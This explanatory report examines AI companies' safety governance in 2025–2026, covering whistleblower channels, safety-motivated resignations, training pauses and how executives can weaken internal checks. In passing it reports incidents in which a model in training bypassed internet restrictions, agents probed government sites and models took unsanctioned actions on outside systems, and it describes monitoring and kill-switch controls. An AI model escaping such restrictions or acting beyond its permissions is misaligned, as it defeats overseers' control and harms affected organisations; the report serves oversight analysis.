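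Anthropic's policy applies to suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and AIWI (2025) stresses that it doesn't cover all violations of law. Someone who thinks that the company has followed its scaling policy, but that the scaling policy is too weak, therefore has no breach to report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but the anonymous channel is specifically for breaches. When Anthropic removes a commitment from its scaling policy, staff can no longer report a failure to meet that commitment as a breach.

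Outsiders can't tell from either policy whether the channel works. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what they do about them. OpenAI hadn't agreed to this by late 2025. Meta and Alphabet didn't answer Transformer's questions about publishing a policy, and one company, which Koch wouldn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. A director could already ask their own company for the number of reports and what was done about them. If a company has thousands of staff, several recent incidents and no reports, its staff probably don't trust the channel.

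### Three resignations

Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon all left a frontier company over safety and said so publicly, but they had different complaints.

| | Work | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superintelligent AI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his team struggled to get computing power | OpenAI dissolved the team; Leike joined Anthropic |
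| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | AI governance at OpenAI | He no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI | OpenAI dropped its exit terms; the "Right to Warn" letter |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining research at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself | More than 125 million views; public agreement from a senior colleague |

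Leike had the most authority of the three and a specific complaint about the resources OpenAI had promised his team. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with him, announced his departure the same week. OpenAI then moved the team's remaining members to other groups. Later that month, its board set up the Safety and Security Committee. Leike's criticism may have sped this up, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model and dealing with the exit-agreement scandal. The clearest effect of his resignation was that a rival gained an experienced alignment researcher.

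Kokotajlo was much less senior but achieved the most visible change. He had a document he could refuse to sign, and OpenAI could fix the problem in a week without delaying any model. The change also lowered the financial cost of criticising the company for everyone after him. But he had resigned because he distrusted OpenAI's conduct on the way to AGI, and there is no sign that his departure changed that conduct.

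Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when his first shares would vest. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was worried that companies would cut corners as competition intensified. Anthropic's anonymous channel would not have helped him, because he wasn't alleging a breach.

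*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply is better evidence about the danger than Coxon's resignation, because he knew more about Anthropic's safety work than Coxon did and still worked there.

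Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* within a week of Coxon's resignation, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes both the essay and the resignation as adding to the pressure on Congress. Amodei had signed a statement on pacing in July, so he might have published the essay even if Coxon had not resigned. Donald Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

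### Leaving or staying

The best argument for leaving is that capable researchers speed up the work that worries them. Coxon did pretraining research, which makes models more powerful, and he had no formal say over whether a run went ahead. By staying, he would have kept contributing to the race for a small chance of influencing it. Leaving also made him more believable. People often dismiss warnings from AI companies as marketing, which is much harder to do when the person giving the warning has just given up his shares.

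If executives have heard and ignored the same objection several times, a safety researcher who stays may mainly help the company look careful. David Robinson seems to have reached roughly this view before he left OpenAI.

The best argument for staying is that the company will make its next decision anyway, with whoever is left. OpenAI's researchers could object to GPT-6.1 Astra because they still worked there. Suppose that ten people review a safety case, and each has a 10% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 65%. If five resign and nobody replaces them, it falls to 41%. (The real fall would probably be larger if, as Hirschman thought, the people who care most leave first.)

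In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Each person who left may have had a good reason, but their departures left OpenAI with about half as many safety staff to object to its later models.

The choice therefore depends a lot on the job. People who can veto a run, write the dissent against it or design the tests should usually stay until the board itself has refused them, because their replacements may be less stubborn. People who mainly make models more capable give up little influence over safety by leaving, and the company loses their work. Coxon urged researchers who remained to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, and suggested pacing agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some capability work.

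People who resign will have more effect if their complaint is specific. Kokotajlo objected to OpenAI's exit terms, which the company could address by changing them, and everyone could see whether it had. A researcher who names the run, the missing safeguard and the executive who refused her gives directors claims they can check, though she should first ask a lawyer how much she can disclose.

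## What was paused in 2026 and how to check a pause

A company that announces a pause could say exactly what it has stopped and what would let it start again. In 2026, companies usually left out some of these details, and press reports disagreed about some of the others.

### The year's pauses

At least nine stops and delays at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta became public during the year, not counting OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra:

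| When | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Stated decision-maker | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's general release of Mythos | Sales of other Claude models | Anthropic thought Mythos too dangerous for the public | Anthropic | About four months | Unclear |
| Over by about early July | OpenAI staff's use of a model built for long tasks | Unclear | Unwanted actions during internal use | OpenAI | Unknown | New tests, better alignment and monitoring |
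| 20 July to early August (probable dates) | OpenAI's RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Some research, under tighter controls | Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | OpenAI's work on Astra outside its most secure systems | Astra work inside them; work on other models | Framework rule on the Critical level | OpenAI | Varied by workload | Each workload has to meet the new security standard |
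| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | OpenAI | Between 10 and 39 days | More evidence of alignment and of working safeguards |
| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | Unclear | Probably incidents during evaluations | Anthropic | Several weeks for RL | Unclear |
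| Disclosed by 15 September | Meta's launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Meta | Unknown | Unclear |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days for one run, perhaps fewer for the rest | Confirm the repair and test the systems further |
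| November to January | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | Smaller experiments and product releases | No incident; Anthropic wanted a higher standard | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment |

None of the companies seems to have named the person who ordered any of these pauses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, says that people still decide whether to pause systems, but it doesn't say which people.

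Amodei described the Mythos delay in a post in October. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic didn't announce Mythos until April, so part of the four months may have been ordinary testing. A company can also keep using an unreleased model, so four months without a release slows its research much less than four months without training.

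The details of Anthropic's August pauses are less clear. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company's post of 31 August, says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. But on 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If those weeks had ended by 31 August, Anthropic had stopped some of its own training at about the time it expressed this view. It may have considered its pause much smaller than OpenAI's.

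Even less is public about Meta. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down. A month earlier, the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had presented Meta as the company that wasn't slowing down. The original launch date and the length of the delay don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a safety pause or an ordinary delay.

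### Conflicting dates and triggers

OpenAI gave two different impressions of why it paused RL in the summer. Fortune reports that on 18 August OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its September research post, OpenAI said it had paused RL after the Hugging Face incident, to act on its commitment to slow down when it couldn't proceed safely. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports that OpenAI said it paused some frontier training after the incident, including training related to Astra.

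The dates suggest that the break-in caused the two-week pause. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. From then until 6 August, most of the computing power for RL experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the new protections. The two weeks probably fell in this period.

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. That was too late to have started a pause in July, but it led to a second set of restrictions on Astra itself. Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow the model's development because its framework required it to. Astra then had no clear release date, so nobody could say how long the launch would be delayed.

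Fortune also wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. In its own post that day, OpenAI said only that the model "may" meet the threshold, and it designated the model Critical on 1 September. The company therefore applied the rule before it was sure the model met the threshold, which is safer than waiting.

Either cause could explain the hold on OpenAI's largest RL run. OpenAI cited both in its August announcement and doesn't seem to have published a planned start date. The run was on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI let it go ahead on 28 August. If the hold began with the shutdown on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

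Reports of the September pause differ on its cause and date. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, connects it with agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government sites. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to a separate event on 20 September, when a model in training bypassed the company's internet restrictions. The incident report, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, confirms that OpenAI gave this cause. It says that OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. The trouble over government sites probably also made the decision more urgent.

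OpenAI said it resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start on 20 September, so the date of 2 September in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* looks like it is missing a zero. OpenAI stopped only one run on 20 September, and the wider pause came later. IANS reported it on 27 September, so most of the affected work stopped for between four and 11 days.

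Fortune called the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. That description leaves out the earlier pause in staff's use of the long-task model, perhaps because it affected internal deployment, not training. OpenAI described the earlier pause on 20 July, the same day it shut down the training service, and said it had begun restoring access several weeks before.

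### Six questions about an announced pause

A company can announce a pause truthfully and still lose almost no time. Six questions help to work out how much an announcement means:

1. Was there a schedule before the pause?
2. What does the pause exclude?
3. What did it cost in money, staff or time?
4. Who set the condition for restarting, and did they set it in advance?
5. Can an outsider verify that the work stopped and that the company met the condition?
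6. Did other work make up the time?

People tend to overlook how much lost time a company can make up after a pause, although this may matter more than anything else on the list. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a given level of capability. By that definition, a pause works only if the next very capable model arrives later than it would have without the pause.

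OpenAI's September research post reports that in the week after the company restricted Astra on 7 August, it gave Astra-class models 59.2% fewer GPUs (the chips that do the training) and gave other models 17.2% more. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that for every 100 GPUs working on Astra-class models before the restriction, about 293 were working on other models. Afterwards there were about 41 and 343, so the total fell by roughly 2%.

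OpenAI may have lost more than 2% of its progress, because researchers probably learned less from weaker models than they would have from Astra. The figures cover only the restriction of 7 August. The shutdown on 20 July caused a sharp fall in RL computing, and OpenAI didn't say how much other work replaced it. Still, the company concluded that computing power under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Anyone judging a pause should probably assume the same until the company shows otherwise.

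### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so only the company knows what it moved, as the blog Tech Trenches points out. But there is one good piece of evidence that it moved something. According to the blog, Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus filed on 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", and said this was to protect the model's weights from theft. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) Because Anthropic disclosed the delay before November, it can't have invented it to excuse a start date it had already missed.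 The blogger believes the delay is real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The length is less certain, because "November to January" could mean about one to three months. If Anthropic meant exactly 42 days, the original date can't have been earlier than 20 November, since 42 days after that is 1 January. A run planned for 1 November would be at least 61 days late. Anthropic could settle the length by publishing both dates.

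Anthropic might also have had little use for a November start. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is a post on the forum LessWrong that reproduces Amodei's paragraph about the delay. A commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the next weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. In that case the delay would set Anthropic back very little, because its computers would have been busy with RL regardless. To rule this out, an outsider would need to see the computing schedule from before the decision.

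Smaller internal experiments are continuing during the delay, according to Teknofilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad*. Researchers can therefore keep improving the training method for Anthropic's next model until the large training run starts. Anthropic has also continued to release products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it is holding some newer models back from general release until it can detect misuse better.

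The clearest evidence of a sacrifice is the reassignment of staff. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the pretraining, RL and inference (running finished models) teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A hundred people is only about 2% of the Anthropic employees on LinkedIn, but it is probably a much larger share of those who know how to train a frontier model. Many employees can also see for themselves whether a transfer of this size has happened. Amodei also said that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. This is weaker evidence of a sacrifice, because he says AI tools are finding flaws on this scale across the industry.

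Anthropic both sets the condition for restarting and decides whether that condition has been met. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company had at the time, but his explanation of the delay doesn't say how to measure either. If training begins in January, outsiders won't know whether Anthropic reached the standard or went ahead without reaching it. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, has a similar doubt about Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely. He sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognise that point and then stop.

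Anthropic could address some of this by publishing the standard before the run begins. OpenAI was a little more open about its long-task model. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It later published examples of what the safeguards had still missed, all of which it judged low severity. The replays were weak evidence, since a model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour, but readers could at least see what the company had checked.

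Outsiders can't currently verify Anthropic's delay, although faking one would be risky. Jacob Young, another LessWrong commenter, expected someone to blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Because Anthropic told investors about the delay, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act should protect an employee who reported a reasonable belief that the delay was fake, but not one who only thought Anthropic had declared its security good enough too soon.

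It is too early to know whether Anthropic will make up the time. Some of the people it moved came from pretraining, which should make catching up harder. But six more weeks of small experiments could make the big run more efficient once it starts.

### The 14-day rule

The same essay introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Teknofilo illustrates the purpose with a model that finds a faster way to train its successor. If researchers apply the discovery at once, they have less time to learn the model's limitations. Safety work is exempt from the wait, but only once Anthropic considers the model safe for internal use.

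The rule delays research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, then in 14 days without it they would miss out on 2.8 days' worth of work at the old pace, which would take about 2.3 days with the new model. The delay may be shorter still if Anthropic would have spent part of those two weeks testing the model anyway. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would set research back 10 to 15 days. He calls Anthropic's own version an experiment and a small first step, which seems about right.

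Tech Trenches complains that the essay doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model, or publish the record. Amodei suggests only that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work. Keeping such a record shouldn't be difficult. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that gives every research job its own identifier. The software running a model has to get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. If staff stop a job, Control Room refuses permission, and all output from that job ends within 35 seconds. An assessor with access to the permission history could work out which jobs ran during a pause. Anthropic would need something similar to prove it had kept to its own rule.

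### How much of a lead a pause costs

Simple arithmetic supports Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay, at least before Anthropic makes up any of the time. If a company is *L* days ahead, pauses for *D* days and later recovers *R* of them, the share of its lead that it loses is

(*D* − *R*) / *L*

Three months is about 91 days and six months about 183, which gives these results:

| Pause | Days lost | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
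|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay, with no time recovered | 42 | 46% | 23% |
| Anthropic's delay, with 18 days recovered | 24 | 26% | 13% |
| OpenAI's two-week RL pause | 14 | 15% | 8% |
| OpenAI's September stop, from the first run it stopped | 11 | 12% | 6% |
| OpenAI's wider September stop, if it began on the 27th | 4 | 4% | 2% |

The 18 days are hypothetical. Anthropic would recover that much if the extra preparation let it finish a 90-day training run 20% sooner.

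The percentages for OpenAI are probably too high, because a company that stops RL can still make progress in other ways. They also hold only if rivals kept working. If a rival pauses too, a company loses only the difference between the two pauses. OpenAI's two stops add up to at most 25 days, so Anthropic might have lost about 17 days to OpenAI rather than 42. RogerDearnaley, who also commented on LessWrong, thought that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's delay, in which case neither has gained on the other. Amodei puts Chinese developers six to 12 months behind, and the full 42 days would be 12% to 23% of that gap.

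A pause also forgoes more progress when research is moving faster. Tech Trenches reports an estimate by METR, based on a stay inside Anthropic, that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. At that speed, losing 42 days of work would mean losing as much progress as 84 days produced at the earlier pace. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the equivalent could be anywhere from 55 to 126 days.

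### OpenAI's 11 days

OpenAI's September stop was much shorter than Anthropic's delay but is easier to believe. Outsiders didn't need to know a schedule, because OpenAI stopped work already under way. It also said it wouldn't resume training the model involved in the incident, so it presumably lost much of what it had spent on that training.

OpenAI's wording left room for some work to continue. It said it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies to all three, pretraining could have gone on, since a model learning to predict text doesn't use tools. OpenAI later announced that it had resumed RL and internal use, and press reports of that announcement don't mention pretraining. OpenAI could also decide which models counted as its most capable.

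OpenAI set its restart conditions in advance, and they were more specific than Anthropic's. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its restrictions and then test the system further. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power on AI agents that looked for ways out, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service they attacked. OpenAI then restarted frontier training with no internet access and said it would keep the block until it considered its safeguards adequate. The testing seems to have changed what the company did, although nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that it was ready.

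Outsiders learned about the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the pause was about three times as long as it was. On 22 October, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published a separate review that found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

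There don't seem to be public figures on how OpenAI used its computers during those 11 days. If other work had again made up for 85% of the loss, the net loss would have been less than two days of computing time. The recovery was probably smaller, because the September stop covered all of the most capable models and left fewer places to move the work.

### What set off each pause

Three of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents: the pause in staff use of the long-task model, the two-week RL pause and the September stop. Anthropic's August pauses probably did too, since Business Standard lists Anthropic among the companies whose models had taken unsanctioned actions on other organisations' systems.

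Only the restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a rule in a safety framework. OpenAI wrote the rule and judged the evidence itself, but the rule, unlike the incidents, was a reason to restrict Astra for what it might be able to do. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI held the largest RL run because of both an incident and a framework rule, and hasn't said whether either alone would have been enough.

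No company has given staff pressure as its reason for a pause, and in two cases the order of events rules out the best-known examples of staff pressure as the cause. OpenAI shut down its training service eight days before employees published "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay to investors about a month before Axios reported that employees were debating whether to stop training new models. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring well before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company paused only after the break-in.

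Staff may have had more influence on Anthropic's pretraining delay, since more than 500 of its employees had signed the statement by then and Jacob Coxon had resigned over the race to build self-improving AI. Outsiders can't know whether researchers also objected privately to a November start. It is also unclear how the coming share sale affected the decision. Anthropic warned investors in October that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, which it seems unlikely to have said for publicity. But five weeks later, Amodei cited the delay as proof that the company holds itself to a higher standard. The companies behind Mythos and Muse both cited safety, but it isn't publicly known who first argued for holding the models back.

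## How executives can get round internal checks

OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August 2026 because of a rule it had written itself, though its executives had other options. Executives who want to continue such work can change the rule, shorten the test that would trigger it, give the safety team too little computing power, or use the model only where the rule doesn't apply. They can do most of this without breaking any rule, and each action can also have an innocent explanation.

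### Rewriting the rule

A company that writes its own safety framework can amend a commitment before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI says this policy included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it won't promise to do alone.

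Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies didn't finish before more powerful models were available. The US government had also come to favour competitiveness over safety. And a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. The research organisation RAND had called its own top security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined these safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

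PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". An internal check that depends on one insider doesn't protect against management decisions that the insider agrees with.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) develops Kaplan's point. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation. Semafor reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training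 run by at least six weeks, although no law required it to. It could evidently manage a short pause, though the old pledge might have required a much longer one.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments. In Anthropic's defence, it published its reasons, kept the old versions online and set itself public goals with dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met its red-teaming goal almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outside hackers it pays to find flaws. Another goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development, is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and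 can change them.

Smaller edits to a safety policy attract less attention and can matter as much. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the threats that one of its security standards must protect against, the same month it first activated the safeguards at that level. In July 2026 it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive its unredacted Risk Reports, and now requires only that at least 200 employees do. Two hundred is under 4% of the Anthropic employees on LinkedIn, and less than half the number who signed "Pacing the Frontier" later that month. Anthropic gives no reason for this change in its public log, though secrecy is an obvious one. Fewer employees may now be able to notice if a report leaves something out.

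An observer can spot a threshold change that suits the company by applying the old wording to its newest model. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July, and said both changes were meant to track the danger better. If a later model would have crossed the old threshold but stays below the new one, directors should ask for a fuller explanation.

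### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI can relax its safeguards without amending its framework if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, and it must also meet the conditions described earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when the framework came out. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any use of the clause so far.

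OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, but that requires little if the rival has almost no protections. It also promises that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase overall risk. But once one dangerous model is widely available, a second may add little risk, and a third even less. Five companies could each conclude that their own model adds little risk and relax their safeguards, although none would have agreed to all five doing so.

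Anthropic worries about careless developers setting the pace, and a clause like OpenAI's gives them a way to do it. Anthropic's own policy has a clause that works in the opposite direction. The company aims to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A careless rival can therefore stop Anthropic from tightening its safeguards but doesn't lower what it has already promised. (Its Risk Reports can still rely on marginal risk, if the board and the trust agree.)

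OpenAI has to publicly acknowledge any adjustment to its safeguards, so weakening them without acknowledgement would be a sign of evasion. It would also be suspicious if a launch report compared a model's dangers mainly with those of rival models instead of with the company's own threshold.

### Shortening the test

Executives can also keep a safety threshold in place but make it less likely that tests will show a model exceeds it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests of GPT-4o, finishing them in about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and one person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

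A week of safety testing may have been enough for GPT-4o, which wasn't very dangerous by today's standards. But in 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Suppose that a particular danger takes testers 60 days to find on average, and that they are equally likely to find it on any day. The chance that they find it within *t* days is then

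1 − *e*^(−*t*/60)

This gives them an 11% chance in one week and a 95% chance in six months. If automated tests made the search ten times faster, they would have a 69% chance in one week. OpenAI has defended its shorter tests partly by pointing to automation, and it could be right. A short test is evidence of evasion only if the company hasn't found a faster way to search.

OpenAI's practice has improved in some respects. It published GPT-4o's safety report about three months after launch, but published GPT-6.2's on launch day. It also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra close to its planned release, after bad results. But executives still cited the release schedule when two employees complained about poor monitoring in 2026.

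The clearest sign that executives are getting round safety tests is a launch date they fixed before the tests were finished. A board director can ask when the testers received the final version of the model and when a test result last changed a launch date.

### Withholding resources

Executives can limit a safety team's work by denying it computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, based on half a dozen sources, that the team never got close to this. It received a much smaller amount from the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled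 a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. With Sutskever gone, the team had lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start, which would suggest that nobody had ever budgeted for the promise.

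OpenAI also never told the team how to calculate the 20%, according to one source. It could have meant an equal amount each year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. If the promise meant 20 units of computing power at 5 units a year, and the company's annual total started at 100 units and doubled every year, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team 5% of the total in the first year, 2.5% in the second and about 0.6% in the fourth.

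This makes one widely repeated figure hard to interpret. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of computing power. That figure alone doesn't prove a breach if it means a share of a fast-growing total. Kahn's evidence is stronger because his sources compared the computing power the team received with what OpenAI had in July 2023.

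OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. When Leike resigned and complained publicly about computing power, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and said OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasise testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones. That priority is defensible, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

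Outsiders should distrust any promise of resources that lacks a baseline and a yearly schedule. Directors can also ask how many chip-hours the safety teams requested and received each quarter. Building safety work into training helps too. As long as OpenAI requires its new monitoring for every run, no team has to request computing power for it each quarter.

### Keeping the model inside

Some safeguards apply only when a company deploys a model, so a company can avoid them by not releasing it. OpenAI can do this with a model at the "High" level unless it classes the model as a significant internal agent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology would need safeguards against malicious users, but not against the model acting on its own, however heavily staff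 relied on it.

There seems to be no public case of an executive holding back a release to avoid a rule. The closest is OpenAI's long-task model, but OpenAI paused staff access when the model misbehaved, which is the opposite of evading a rule. The case shows that a model can cause trouble before the company considers releasing it.

The gap is becoming more important. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused general release of new advanced models. Amodei says internal launches have also been delayed. But Anthropic can still use its new models internally, and it can use them for safety research even during the 14-day wait. Its own staff may therefore be almost the only users of its most powerful models, under rules that the company can change.

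Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. For the wider industry, it recommends stronger protection once AI can automate research, including controls that stop even the chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use. Few companies have acknowledged in writing that their own chief executive might be the threat. However, stronger protection of this kind is among the recommendations that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

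The recommendation also takes effect late. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research was making overall progress twice as fast. A company could use a model very heavily before meeting either condition. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate is narrower than Anthropic's measure, but close enough that directors should ask for the company's own figure. According to Mathur, Amodei now wants the law to require risk assessments before training and internal deployment. Such a law would close much of the gap.

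An observer should look for a growing difference between the models a company sells and the ones its staff use. The board can track this by asking how much computing power goes to unreleased models, how many employees have access to them, and how long each model has been in use without a full review.

### Paying staff in shares

Employees who stand to lose money from a pause have a reason to keep quiet even if executives don't silence them. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years, and staff can usually sell vested shares only when the company arranges a sale or lists on a stock exchange. OpenAI was arranging such a sale when its board dismissed Altman in 2023, so the employees who demanded his return were also protecting the price at which they could sell their shares. Several of Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested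 shares under OpenAI's old exit terms, or both. OpenAI has since dropped those terms, which it said it had never enforced.

Share ownership can also make it easier to speak up, because people who have sold enough shares can afford to lose their jobs. The effect depends on what kind of wealth an employee has. Suppose a researcher has $1 million in unvested shares, $2 million in vested shares that she can't sell yet, and $1 million in the bank. If the company dismisses her, she loses the unvested $1 million. If it pauses and its share price falls by 20%, she loses $600,000. Once she has sold her vested shares, the same fall costs her only $200,000, so she has much less to lose by supporting a pause, but being dismissed for demanding one would still cost her the full $1 million.

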